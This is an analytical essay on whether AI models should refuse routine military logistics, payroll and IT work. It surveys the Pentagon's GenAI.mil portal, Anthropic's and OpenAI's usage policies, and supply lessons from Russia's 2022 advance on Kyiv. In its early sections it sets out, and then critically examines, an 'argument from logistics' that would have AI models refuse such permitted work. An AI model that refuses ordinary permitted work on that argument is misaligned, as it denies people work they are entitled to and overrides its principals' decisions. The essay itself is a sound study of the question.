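# Should AI models refuse ordinary military logistics, personnel and IT work?

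## Ordinary military office work and the case for refusing it

Military logistics is the work of supplying, moving and maintaining an armed force. Armies also need personnel administration, which covers payroll, recruitment and postings, and IT support, which keeps computers and networks working. Much of this work resembles back-office work at a railway or a hospital chain. Since December 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has offered its staff commercial AI models for such work. These are programs like ChatGPT that write text and code on request. The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

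Hardly anyone objects to an AI model helping with a military leave form. The case for refusing such work is that an army fights with the supplies it is sent and the people its personnel offices recruit and pay. On this view, a model that helps with parts and payroll may do as much harm as one that helps aim a gun, and perhaps it should refuse both.

### What the work consists of

NATO's current *Allied Joint Doctrine for Sustainment of Operations* defines logistics as planning and carrying out the "supply, movement, maintenance and services" that support military operations. On an ordinary day, a clerk counts tyres in a depot and works out when to reorder, a movement planner books rail wagons for a brigade's vehicles, a workshop schedules inspections, and someone arranges the laundry.

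Organisations define logistics differently. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff count health services, engineering and contract support among their core logistics capabilities, whereas NATO now treats medical support and infrastructure as separate from logistics. *Elements of Sustainment*, The Lightning Press' commercial digest of US Army doctrine, includes the "design and development" of equipment, which read literally would cover the drawings for a missile. So you can't tell much about how close a job is to the fighting from the label "logistics" alone.

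In the NATO manual, personnel support covers everything needed to administer a force, keep its members capable and in good spirits, and look after their families. In practice, that means pay, promotions, job descriptions and housing. IT support is the most ordinary of these kinds of work and consists of resetting passwords, patching servers, backing up files, and writing small scripts to move data between spreadsheets.

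A *mundane military request* is a request, made by or on behalf of an armed force, for a task that a civilian employer of similar size would also need done. The definition is based on the task because the user is military, or works for the military, in every case. A rough test is to cross out the military nouns and see whether a supermarket chain could have sent what remains. "Forecast how many brake pads our trucks will need next quarter" passes this test, but "Tell us which of these vehicles to hit first" doesn't.

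The method's weakness is that almost any request passes if enough details are crossed out. A request to plan delivery routes for shells to guns that are now firing, which only an army would need, can be shortened to "plan delivery routes", which a parcel company does every day. A fair description therefore has to keep the cargo, the destination and the purpose wherever the person asking has given them. Calling a task "mundane" also doesn't show that it is harmless, because whether ordinary help is harmless is the question in dispute.

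### GenAI.mil

US service members, civilian employees and contractors already use commercial AI models for unclassified work, some of it sensitive, through a portal called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon launched it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Anthropic's Claude is not on the portal because Anthropic wanted contractual limits that the Pentagon would not accept.

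About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before GenAI.mil launched. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that the portal had 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that by September 2026, 1.7 million of some 3 million personnel had used it and about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). He also said the department would extend the leading commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks.

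Officials' figures are not always consistent. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, spoke of 1.5 million people using AI every day. That is three times Mazol's later count of daily users, and Michael was probably giving the number who had ever logged on. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day after Harper's article, gives a weekly figure from the department's top AI officer that is larger than the 1.7 million people who had supposedly ever used the portal. The 1.7 million figure was already in use at the end of August, so it may have been out of date. On any of these counts, though, a large share of the US military's workforce has used a commercial model at work.

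A user at Navy Recruiting Command used AI to build an automated database for managing personnel and accounts in three months instead of several years. The department estimates that the database saves ten weeks of labour a year. At Fort Hood in Texas, the Army's 418th Contracting Support Brigade has run three AI agents since April 2026 (agents are models set up to carry out a task in several steps without a prompt for each one). One writes market research reports, another drafts statements of the work a contractor must perform, and the third reviews those statements (Rodriguez, 2026, *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support*). The brigade's customers at Fort Hood are an armoured corps and its subordinate units.

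The department also uses AI to prepare reports it owes to Congress. Michael described one that would take 200 staff hours and now takes five. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) quotes a similar account from Jacob Glassman, another senior official, about a short-staffed team that took about a week to produce what it considered its best report in five years. Neither official named the report.

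The department picked these success stories itself. Glassman conceded that there might never be "cold, hard metrics" for the time saved, and when DefenseScoop asked in the first months about real-world uses, it found the department "broadly unforthcoming". The stories are decent evidence of which tasks people bring to the portal, but poor evidence of how much it helps. The tasks do fit the account of a person familiar with the uses at OpenAI, who told Fortune magazine that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists of routine, document-heavy jobs in HR, logistics and contracting (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*).

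Michael separates this work from combat. In his June remarks, he said the portal was for "the average employee" and discussed other uses of AI separately, such as working out the best moment to strike a target that people have already chosen. The separation is looser in practice. At the launch, officials named warfighting as one of the portal's three main uses, alongside intelligence and organisational work (DefenseScoop, 2025). *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes how the Pentagon has also placed technical experts in operational units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to build the tools into their routines. In April, during a shaky ceasefire in the US war with Iran, Glassman said that the conflict was touching most people in the department almost daily and that AI was making them "incredibly more efficient".

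### Four places to withhold help

A company that wanted to keep its model out of this work could act at any of four points, which people often confuse with one another.

A company's usage policy is its published rules on what its AI products may be used for. A ban in the policy formally binds customers but does not stop the model from answering. To enforce it, the company has to notice a breach and then act on it, for instance by closing the account.

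The contract applies to one customer, and its terms can be stricter or looser than the published policy. The limits that kept Claude off GenAI.mil were contract terms.

In the strict sense, a refusal is a model declining a request because its developer trained it to turn down requests of that kind. The refusal depends only on what the model can read in the conversation, which is usually not much. The model cannot look up who is typing or where a spreadsheet will go next.

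A filter is a separate program that scans the model's incoming requests or its answers and blocks anything in a forbidden category. The developer can loosen a filter for one customer without changing the model. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions safeguards "at the model and platform level" that support all lawful uses, so the company evidently applies safeguards at more than one of these points for the same customer.

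The effect of a ban on military logistics work depends on how it is imposed. If a quartermaster asks for a forecast of truck parts and only the usage policy forbids it, the quartermaster gets the forecast and the army has broken the rules. If the contract forbids it, the Pentagon's lawyers knew that before anyone logged on, and the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. If the model is trained to refuse, it replies that it won't help. If a filter blocks the output, the model may have produced a good forecast that the quartermaster never sees.

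The four can also conflict, as when a model refuses work that the company's own policy allows or does work that the policy bans. Whether models *should refuse* is a question about training, but the other three points bear on it, because a company that can decline work by contract has less need for a model that refuses logistics requests.

### The argument from logistics

The case for refusal has three premises.

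1. Logistics, in a sense broad enough to include personnel and IT work, largely determines how much force an army can apply.
2. Anyone who knowingly adds to that force contributes to the harm it does.
3. AI models should refuse to contribute to serious harm.

Therefore AI models should refuse military logistics, personnel and IT work.

The first premise is a factual claim about war. Armed forces make similar claims. The NATO manual, for example, gives the purpose of logistics as "to generate and preserve combat power".

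The second premise is a moral claim about helpers, and it depends largely on the word "knowingly". It excludes a farmer who doesn't know that the army bought the wheat, but includes a model told in its instructions that it is drafting contracts for an armoured corps. It also covers help that never goes near a weapon, because of *fungibility*, which means that help with one task frees the recipient's own resources for other purposes, including violence. A sergeant who spends an hour less on travel forms, for example, can spend that hour on something else. OpenAI's head of government business, Joe Larson, told Fortune that ChatGPT would free up time and resources so that personnel could "focus on the mission". Larson meant this as a selling point, but a defender of the second premise could cite it as evidence.

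AI companies already have their models refuse to help a stranger make nerve gas. The third premise extends that refusal to assistance that contributes to serious harm through one or more intermediate steps. It follows from the second premise only if the harm is serious, and few would dispute that an army at war causes serious harm.

The argument doesn't depend on whether the work serves a *weapons function*, meaning a part of a system that finds, selects, aims at or strikes a target. Someone who accepts all three premises can't refuse targeting work but accept payroll, as many people would, because the two differ only in how distant the harm is and perhaps in how much there is, and neither difference exempts payroll from refusal. The argument also doesn't distinguish between armies. As it stands, a model following it would refuse a country repelling an invasion just as it would refuse the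 invader.

### Six test requests

Six requests, running very roughly from easier to harder, show where a proposed limit would fall.

1. *A payroll database.* An army's finance office wants help repairing the database that pays its soldiers. Any large employer could send the same request word for word, and the only difficulty is that soldiers who go unpaid for long tend to stop soldiering.

2. *A truck-parts forecast.* A depot wants to know how many filters and brake pads its trucks will need next quarter. A haulage firm would use the same statistics, but these trucks may carry bread one day and shells the next, and the depot may not know which.

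3. *A maintenance schedule for fighter aircraft.* An air base wants to fit inspections and repairs around the hours its mechanics can work. Airlines solve this problem constantly; here, though, the machine in the hangar is itself a weapon, and a better schedule means more of them ready to fly.

4. *Ammunition resupply routes.* A supply unit wants the quickest safe routes for taking ammunition to troops in combat. The mathematics belongs to parcel delivery and the request doesn't, so this one strains the definition of "mundane" and probably breaks it.

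5. *A conscript call-up system.* A defence ministry wants software that selects names from a register, sends out notices and flags the people who fail to appear. There is no weapon anywhere in it, but the state is compelling the people in the database, and some of them may die as a result, which makes the request hard for a reason that has little to do with distance from a target.

6. *Support for a shared network.* An administrator wants help patching servers that run email and payroll and also host targeting software. The model can't patch the servers for one and leave out the other. Real systems mix work in this way: in an exercise that the U.S. Army's *Contracting personnel use AI, Maven Smart System simulation during warfighter exercise* describes, contracting staff followed their contracts inside Maven, a command system that the US military also uses for targeting, and two of them then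 recommended that all the Army's contracting specialists train on it.

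## What AI companies' rules say about military work

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explicitly bans or allows military logistics, payroll or IT support. Both companies published new usage policies in October 2026 that cover weapons and surveillance in some detail. A supply clerk who wants to forecast demand for brake pads therefore has to infer whether this is allowed from rules written for other uses.

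### The current policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026 and covers everyone who uses its Claude models. Customers may not "develop, produce, modify, design, or test" weapons, mount them on drones or other vehicles, or develop or operate software for testing or running them, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". For buying and selling weapons, the policy bars only illegal deals and attempts to get round export controls.

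Among other changes, the revision extended the ban to software. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the revision as clarification and links it to misuse the company saw over the previous year, including weapons development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude to write guidance or control software for weapons. Writing weapons software isn't logistics, but banning it brings the policy closer to the work of people who maintain military computers.

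In its surveillance rules, Anthropic forbids tracking people or their property without their consent and lists "battlefield management" as an example, alongside facial recognition and predictive policing. The policy doesn't define the term. Armies use it for software that shows commanders where friendly and enemy units are. Such software often shows fuel and ammunition levels too, so it is also a tool for supply officers. Since the clause is about tracking people, it most likely covers watching enemy vehicles and not checking which of an army's own units are short of diesel, though this is a guess about Anthropic's intent.

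Anthropic's *Usage Policy* uses the word "military" once, to forbid interfering with military bases. The policy does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", so it does not rule out armed forces as customers. Anthropic may also agree different limits with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes an early set of these exceptions, from 2024. They let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, such as warning of another country's military preparations, but kept the ban on designing or using weapons. The announcement also offered agencies help with reviewing and preparing documents, which apparently needed no exception.

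OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons. They also forbid using OpenAI's services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval", and require human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in areas such as employment and national security. OpenAI can exempt a particular partner from some of these rules, but only for the use and conditions it has approved.

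OpenAI's rule is stricter than Anthropic's for an ordinary kind of office work because it includes the word "procurement." If the contracting brigade at Fort Hood wanted a model to draft a market survey for rifles, that looks like weapons procurement, so the brigade would need an exemption under OpenAI's policy. Under Anthropic's policy, a lawful purchase breaks no rule about buying weapons. Neither company's weapons rule would apply if the brigade were buying office chairs.

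### User bans, function bans and approval requirements

AI companies have three kinds of rules on military work. A *user ban* bars a customer or a whole sector from using the model for any task. A *function ban* prohibits a task for all users. An *approval requirement* prohibits some work until the company reviews and approves it.

Only a ban on military users would put the argument from logistics into practice, because no other rule treats an army's payroll like its targeting. Some developers have written such bans into the licences of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Meta's 2024 terms for its Llama 3 models prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", although that November Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors. The Chinese developer DeepSeek prohibited "military use in any way"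 in the licence for its V3 model in December 2024. A month later it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows use for any purpose.

Those bans applied to an army's finance office as well as its artillery, but neither company could see who was running a downloaded model or cut off their access. Google and xAI supply models to GenAI.mil, so both companies allow at least one armed force to use their models for office work, whatever their published terms rule out.

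Anthropic relies mainly on banning specific functions. These bans don't prevent an army from using the company's models to forecast which parts it will need. Anthropic has to keep rewriting the bans as people find new uses for the models, which is roughly what happened in October 2026.

OpenAI bans weapons uses and requires approval for national security uses. The approval process lets OpenAI distinguish between cases that a short rule would treat alike, such as fuel for an ambulance unit and fuel for a tank column. But outsiders can't predict the decisions from the published policy, and much depends on who makes them. Caroline Zier, a Pentagon veteran, now leads OpenAI's work on limits to military use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

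### Payroll, ammunition and the shared network

The payroll database is, as expected, the easiest of the six test requests under Anthropic's policy. Repairing a database doesn't involve weapons or tracking, and the only rules that come close to applying are those on employment. If a model recommends what to pay a particular worker, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the recommendation and the employer to tell the worker that AI played a part. Applying a fixed rule or formula is exempt. Armies mostly set pay from tables of rank and years served, so nearly all military payroll is exempt, though a bonus that depended on the model's opinion of a sergeant would not be.

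OpenAI's policy requires approval for national security purposes but doesn't define the phrase, so it is unclear whether paying soldiers counts. If the purpose depends on the employer, every military request needs approval, even one about a leave form. Payroll is just accounting if the purpose depends on the task. Pentagon staff don't face this uncertainty, because OpenAI has agreed to serve them through GenAI.mil. A finance clerk in a smaller army with an ordinary business account has no such assurance, and neither does a private firm that runs a navy's payroll.

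An older OpenAI statement points towards the broad reading. Its list of national security uses that fitted the company's mission included the use of ChatGPT by the US Agency for International Development, a civilian aid agency, to reduce its staff's administrative work. If paperwork at an aid agency belongs on that list, paperwork at an army presumably does too, though a cautious person would ask first.

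The ammunition request is hard to judge under both policies. A delivery route isn't a weapon, and Anthropic's rule on transferring weapons covers only illegal transfers. But the same section has a clause, mostly about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, that also forbids anyone to acquire, deploy or plan the deployment of "explosive or improvised explosive devices". An artillery shell is plainly an explosive device, and sending it to a battery that is about to fire it looks a lot like planning its deployment. Read literally, the policy might forbid the trucks to carry shells but allow small-arms ammunition, since a rifle cartridge isn't an explosive device. That can't be what anybody intended, and Anthropic probably wrote the clause with bomb-makers in mind.

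A broader clause in Anthropic's policy, under a heading about inciting violence and hatred, forbids customers to "facilitate or promote any act of violence" against people or property. War is such violence. Resupplying guns in action certainly facilitates it, and on the same reading payroll might too. The company also describes the policy, in its introduction, as meant to keep its products from being used to "create or contribute to real-world harm", which is close to the wording of the argument from logistics. Anthropic plainly doesn't read the clause that way, since it excludes no industry and offers contracts to governments. The clause therefore needs some limit on what counts as facilitating, but the policy doesn't give one.

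Under OpenAI's rules, moving ammunition to troops in combat is clearly a national security purpose, so the supply unit needs approval. Whether it also needs an exemption from the weapons ban depends on whether supplying shells counts as weapons "use". Delivering a shell isn't using it in ordinary English, but the policy lists development and procurement alongside use, so OpenAI seems to want to cover a weapon's whole life, and delivery falls between buying and firing. The wording leaves this unclear, so OpenAI's reviewers will have to decide.

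Whether Anthropic's policy allows work on the shared network depends on the word "operate". Anthropic forbids customers to "operate" software for the operation of weapons, and it is unclear whether an administrator who patches a server underneath a targeting program is operating that program. The policy's section on deceptive campaigns forbids customers to "build, improve, maintain, or contribute to" infrastructure designed for such campaigns, but the weapons section mentions neither maintenance nor infrastructure. A lawyer would argue that the omission matters because the company explicitly banned maintenance elsewhere. On the other side, people in IT often say "operations" when they mean patching and backups. The argument from the missing words seems better, so general patching is probably allowed and patching the targeting program itself probably isn't. An administrator who has to do both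 can't be sure of either answer.

OpenAI's policy has no comparable wording. Under it, the administrator needs approval if keeping the network running counts as a national security purpose, and the weapons ban applies if hosting a targeting program counts as using a weapon.

The arguments about the other three requests are less evenly balanced. Nothing in Anthropic's policy restricts the truck-parts forecast. The fighter maintenance schedule is probably allowed too, because the weapons ban doesn't list repairing, although it does list "test", and mechanics do test an aircraft's cannon. The conscript call-up system may be the request that the policy excludes most clearly, even though it involves no weapon. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to make or suggest law enforcement decisions, including whom to investigate or arrest. In a country where failing to report for service is a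 crime, software that flags people who didn't report comes close to suggesting whom to investigate or arrest.

### Earlier rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy came much closer to a user ban, listing "military and warfare" among forbidden uses. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed the phrase, a change The Intercept noticed first, and quoted the company's explanation that some national security uses "align with our mission". OpenAI said it still prohibited using its tools to harm people or develop weapons. Its changelog for 10 January 2024 describes the update as clearer and more specific guidance and doesn't mention the military.

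Whether OpenAI's old ban on military use covered logistics depends on how the ban is read. Sarah Shoker's *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* describes it as a complete prohibition, which would have ruled out army payroll. Shoker joined OpenAI in 2021 and led its geopolitics team for about three years, so people inside the company probably understood the ban that way. But OpenAI had listed military use as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, and a finance office could have argued that payroll carried no such risk. The company was also already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, so either the ban did not cover every military customer or OpenAI had made an unpublished exception.

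After January 2024, OpenAI's remaining bans concerned harm and weapons, so most military supply and office work fell outside them. OpenAI's changelog entry for October 2026 lists approval requirements for national security uses. An army office that could have signed up without approval under the 2024 rules may therefore need it now.

Google, by contrast, never ruled out military office work. In 2018 it faced protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, and defended its object-detection software as "non-offensive". Shoker treats that claim as a warning about such labels. Google then published AI principles promising not to develop weapons, or other technology whose principal purpose was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people. Even these principles, the strictest rules Google has had, allowed personnel work. Google said in them that it would keep working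 with armed forces in other areas, including training and military recruitment.

In February 2025 Google dropped the weapons pledge. Its new principles are more general and cover human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. The change made no difference to work on payroll or truck parts, but it removed "directly facilitate", the one phrase an employee could have cited to object to work on ammunition. The principles also applied to Google and not its customers, so a quartermaster could not have broken them.

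Anthropic's old rules for the police, which were in force for about a year, are the closest parallel to a rule on routine military work because they separated an armed state agency's paperwork from the rest of what it does. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) generally barred official law enforcement uses but made an exception for back-office work, such as internal training, call-centre support, document summaries and accounting. It had no matching exception for armies because Anthropic had no general ban on military use. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic reworded the police rules but said its position had not changed. The current policy instead bans particular functions, such as suggesting whom to charge.

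### OpenAI's national security principles

OpenAI has published more than its rivals about how it decides whether to approve government work. In July 2026 it issued principles, which it introduced in *Government national security partnerships* as a step towards transparency. OpenAI says there that it will not support mass domestic surveillance, war crimes, genocide, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgment and accountability, or uses that evade legal duties and oversight.

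OpenAI's principles don't exclude offensive operations or targeting. OpenAI argues that a line between offence and defence would be unworkable because the same capability can serve either, depending on purpose and context. Systems that automate substantial parts of targeting get "heightened scrutiny", and reviewers are to consider what the system does in targeting, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can manage it effectively. A person needn't approve every action. It can be enough for people to decide in advance what type of target a system may engage, over what area and for how long.

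This seems inconsistent with a usage policy that bans weapons "use" outright. The two are consistent if the policy is the default for everybody and the principles govern what an approved partner may negotiate. An unapproved customer can't use ChatGPT to help aim a gun, but an approved one might be able to, within limits such as the ban in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* on directing autonomous weapons.

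OpenAI's principles do not mention payroll, maintenance or supply, but their test of closeness to the use of force gives a rough ranking. Forecasting demand for parts is far from the use of force, and so is patching a server, even one that runs a targeting program. Supplying ammunition for guns in action is much closer. The ranking is a reasonable guide for reviewers with limited time, but it assumes that distance from violence matters, which defenders of the argument from logistics deny. OpenAI gives no reason for this assumption beyond a general view that decisions about force belong to accountable governments.

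OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into a body of "case law", as in a common law system, with each approval or rejection clarifying the principles for the next. The comparison is weaker than it looks because courts publish their judgments, which lets people outside a case learn the law, while OpenAI doesn't promise to publish its decisions. It promises only to share its precedents within the company, where law and security allow, and to announce changes to the principles themselves. A later OpenAI initiative, *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, aims to help official overseers keep up with the government's use of AI. This may give inspectors a better view, but it won't help a clerk find out whether an earlier request for ammunition routes was approved.

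### Vagueness and flexibility

In an essay from late February 2026, Shoker gives a harsher explanation for this uncertainty. Shoker argues that the companies' public descriptions of what they permit are "vague by design", and that leaders change them often, because loose wording keeps their options open. Shoker often gave OpenAI feedback on its military policies before leaving the company in June 2025.

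The main example is a Pentagon drone-swarm trial that used OpenAI's open models. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the use would have to comply with the company's usage policy. The model turned spoken commands into digital ones, which counts as helping to build a weapon if the weapon includes everything in the chain that ends in a strike, but as transcription if the model is considered alone. Shoker argues that the policy supports both readings, so the public learned very little from the spokesperson's assurance. The work of the shared network's administrator can be read in the same two ways.

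The policies are vague, as the ammunition routes show, but it is harder to establish that the vagueness is deliberate. Shoker was in a good position to know, but presents the essay as opinion, draws only on public reporting, and cites no document in which anyone asks for looser wording. The changelog entry that passed off the end of a military ban as clearer guidance fits the charge. The October 2026 rules fit it less well, because Anthropic's weapons section became more specific, and a company that writes "without our review and approval" is at least open about keeping the decision for itself.

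There are also legitimate reasons to word rules flexibly. OpenAI's argument about offence and defence applies to logistics too. "Maintenance" can mean changing a truck's oil or preparing a bomber for a mission that night, and a rule that used the word would get one of them wrong. Precise rules also become outdated. Few people drafting a policy in 2021 would have thought to cover software agents that write an army's contracts. And a dishonest customer can use a detailed list of what is forbidden to work out what to leave out of a request.

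These reasons are strong for ammunition and shared networks, where the answer depends on details that no drafter can foresee, but weak for payroll. A company doesn't need a body of case law to decide whether an army may have help with payroll, and Anthropic settled the equivalent question for police forces with the single word "accounting". OpenAI could do the same by stating whether administrative work for an armed force counts as a national security purpose. Shoker asks companies to tell the public and their own employees much more plainly what they allow, which would take one sentence for the easy requests.

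## How far supply and administration decide wars

The argument from logistics assumes that supply and administration largely determine how much force an army can apply. Its defenders often treat three claims as one: that an army can't fight without supplies, that the better-supplied side wins, and that one more tool in the supply office changes the result. History strongly supports the first claim but only partly supports the second, and there is little evidence about the third.

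The *total effect* of logistics is what an army would lose if all its supply and administration stopped, which is nearly everything. The *marginal effect* of a tool is the difference it makes to an army that already has trucks, clerks and older software. The distinction matters because an AI model never provides an army's whole supply system. An army with no trucks stops within days, but that is little evidence of how much one more truck would help an army that already has 400.

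### Armies that lived off the land

*Supplying War* (1977), by the historian Martin van Creveld, is probably the best-known history of military supply. It covers European campaigns from the Thirty Years War to Patton's in the Second World War. Van Creveld looks to movement and supply, which most military historians had mentioned only in passing, to explain outcomes such as Napoleon's success in 1805 and failure in 1812.

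Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld’s “Supplying War”* summarises van Creveld's model, in which an army before the late nineteenth century could easily carry all the ammunition it needed. Its main problem was finding food for the men and fodder for the horses. Armies mostly took both from the country they marched through, and they kept doing so until the First World War despite better roads and railways. Supply therefore limited where an army could go, but a general probably depended more on the local harvest than on a supply office. Van Creveld was also sceptical about the value of detailed military planning, so his book fits poorly with the view that better planning tools would transform an army.

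The book's main critic, fellow historian John Lynn, thinks van Creveld exaggerates how little changed between 1625 and 1914. Lynn also objects to the phrase "living off the land". Davie explains in *Supplying War*, a retrospective on the book, that Lynn breaks it down into practices that include billeting, requisitions, hired contractors and supply posts along military roads, as well as plunder. Several of these need a good deal of paperwork, so Lynn's version gives administrators a larger part. Lynn adds that leaving out naval warfare and the American experience probably distorts some of van Creveld's conclusions. The naval omission is serious here because a ship can't live off the land. Neither can a modern artillery battery, since it can't forage for shells.

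### The road to Kyiv

In November 2021, three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, US Army lieutenant colonel Alex Vershinin estimated how far Russian trucks could sustain an advance. His article, *Feeding the Bear* (War on the Rocks, 2021), was mostly about the Baltic states and Poland, but the method applies anywhere. The Russian army moves supplies by rail as far as it can, then by truck. Vershinin assumed that a truck works 12 hours a day, drives at 45 miles per hour, and takes an hour each to load and unload. It can then make three round trips a day to troops 45 miles away, two at 90 miles and one at 180.

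Vershinin concluded from these figures that the army didn't have enough trucks to supply itself more than 90 miles beyond its depots. Rockets made the shortage worse, because replacing a single volley from all the launchers in one field army would take 56 to 90 trucks.

After the invasion, *Russian Logistics and Sustainment Failures in the Ukraine Conflict* (Martin, Barnett and McCarthy, 2023), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the same timings to a Russian army of about 20,500 soldiers. Such a force needs roughly 4,100 to 4,350 tons of supplies a day. Its support brigade could deliver 5,610 tons at 45 miles from the depots, 3,740 at 90 miles and 1,870 at 180. Deliveries would therefore fall short between 60 and 70 miles from the depots. The depots had to be well back from the border, so the shortfall would begin 40 to 60 miles inside Ukraine.

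The advance to Kyiv was roughly 90 miles. Russian troops reached the outskirts on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion began, but a week later a column up to 40 miles long was stuck almost 20 miles from the city. *Russian Military Logistics in the Ukraine War* (Schwartz, Fink and colleagues, 2023) describes soldiers looting shops for food and two tank regiments in the north-east abandoning more than 40 tanks for lack of fuel. It also quotes an estimate that Russian troops east of Kyiv could get no further than 90 to 100 kilometres (about 60 miles) from their warehouses, which is very close to the RAND calculation. By 2 April the Russians had withdrawn from the area.

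### Did supply lose the battle?

Martin and colleagues write that the failure of logistics "doomed the initial invasion". Skoglund, Listou and Ekström (2022), in *Russian Logistics in the Ukrainian War*, think instead that the first plan, a quick seizure of the capital, was "probably well supported logistically". They say supplies ran out after the plan failed, when the army had to improvise a different kind of operation that nobody had planned supplies for.

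The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Martin and colleagues also blame the shortages largely on Russia's underestimate of Ukrainian resistance. Planners didn't provide more capacity because they didn't expect to need it. If so, the tanks ran out of fuel because of a political misjudgment, and even a better fuel forecast would have been wrong if it relied on the same misjudgment.

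*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* (Zabrodskyi et al.), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, gives more weight to the state of the troops. The Russians outnumbered the Ukrainians by 12 to 1 on the main approach north of Kyiv. But to keep the invasion secret, Russian commanders gave most units their orders only 24 hours beforehand. Many soldiers drove into towns with unloaded weapons and maps so old that whole towns were missing. Units crowded onto the same roads and blocked the junctions while two Ukrainian artillery brigades shelled them heavily.

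Supply still matters in this account. When the Russians tried to break through west of Kyiv in March, they couldn't bring enough artillery or ammunition forward and took massive casualties. But RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, the published summary, says the study relies on Ukrainian General Staff data, much of it still secret, and describes the study as testimony rather than academic research. Ukrainian officers may well give their own artillery more credit for the outcome than Russian supply problems.

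In the south, Russian forces from Crimea advanced about 120 miles to Kherson, further than the distance to Kyiv, and took the city. According to Schwartz and colleagues, they had working railway lines behind them, which fits Vershinin's emphasis on rail. They also faced weak defences and had probably infiltrated Ukraine's security services, so it's hard to say how much the railways contributed.

The later fighting in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, shows the effect of supply more clearly. The Russians fought near their own railheads there, and by June 2022 they had a 10 to 1 advantage in volume of fire because Ukraine was running out of ammunition. Ukraine then used HIMARS, a long-range rocket launcher from the United States, to hit Russian depots. The Russians moved the depots back, which made deliveries harder, and they lost much of their advantage. This strongly supports the premise as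 worded, since supply largely determined how much force each army could apply.

This evidence supports less strongly the claim that supply decides who wins. Even with ten times the fire, the Russians advanced slowly, which RUSI attributes to the "determination – rather than the capabilities" of the Ukrainian troops. Early in the war, better-trained Ukrainian tank crews had also done well in close fighting in the forests, where Russian numbers mattered less. Morale, training and leadership affect the outcome separately from supply.

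Industrial output is harder to classify. Martin and colleagues count a country's ability to make weapons and ammunition as "strategic logistics". If logistics includes arms factories, it explains far more about who wins, but payroll and spare-parts forecasts become a much smaller part of it. Showing that logistics is decisive under this wide definition therefore doesn't show that office work is decisive.

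There is less evidence about personnel administration, but Zabrodskyi et al. describe one case. Russia fought in battalion tactical groups, which were reinforced battalions that commanders assembled from larger units. About half the members of a new group had barely met before. One group had six tanks and about 400 people and another had 14 tanks and about 800, yet the higher command seems to have treated such groups as interchangeable. A decent database could have shown the difference, but only if its entries were honest, and RUSI describes an army that rewards dishonest reporting.

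### What a tenth more trucks is worth

An invented example shows how the total and marginal effects come apart. Suppose an army has 400 trucks that carry 5 tonnes each, and on an average day 70% of them work. The amount they deliver is:

daily tonnage = trucks × payload × share available × trips per day

At one trip a day, that is 400 × 5 × 0.70 × 1 = 1,400 tonnes. If a maintenance tool raises availability to 77%, the army delivers 1,540 tonnes, 10% more, without buying a truck. On Vershinin's timings, the same trucks make two trips a day to a front 90 miles away and one to a front 180 miles away.

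| Distance to the front | Trips a day | 70% available | 77% available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 miles | 2 | 2,800 tonnes | 3,080 tonnes |
| 180 miles | 1 | 1,400 tonnes | 1,540 tonnes |

Doubling the distance reduces the army's supply by 1,400 tonnes a day, ten times what the tool adds at 180 miles. The army would need 140% of its trucks in working order to make up the loss through repairs alone, which is impossible. A general who advances too far can therefore cancel out any gains from better maintenance.

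The extra 140 tonnes still fills 28 trucks. Martin and colleagues estimate that about 50 trucks could carry the 4,000 shells a day that Russia fired at Grozny, in Chechnya, in the winter of 1999–2000. With the same load per truck, 28 trucks could carry about 2,200 shells, assuming the army has the shells to send. A supply gain can lead to more deaths even if it doesn't change the outcome of the war, and whether the helper shares responsibility for those deaths is a separate, moral question.

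Small improvements can also matter more than the table shows, because only whole trips count. At 100 miles, a round trip takes just under six and a half hours, so only one fits in the 12-hour day. If a route planner saves half an hour per round trip, a second one fits and deliveries double. The same saving at 90 or 180 miles adds no trips. Real convoys are less regular than this, but a tool could plausibly increase deliveries a great deal on a few days while making no difference on most.

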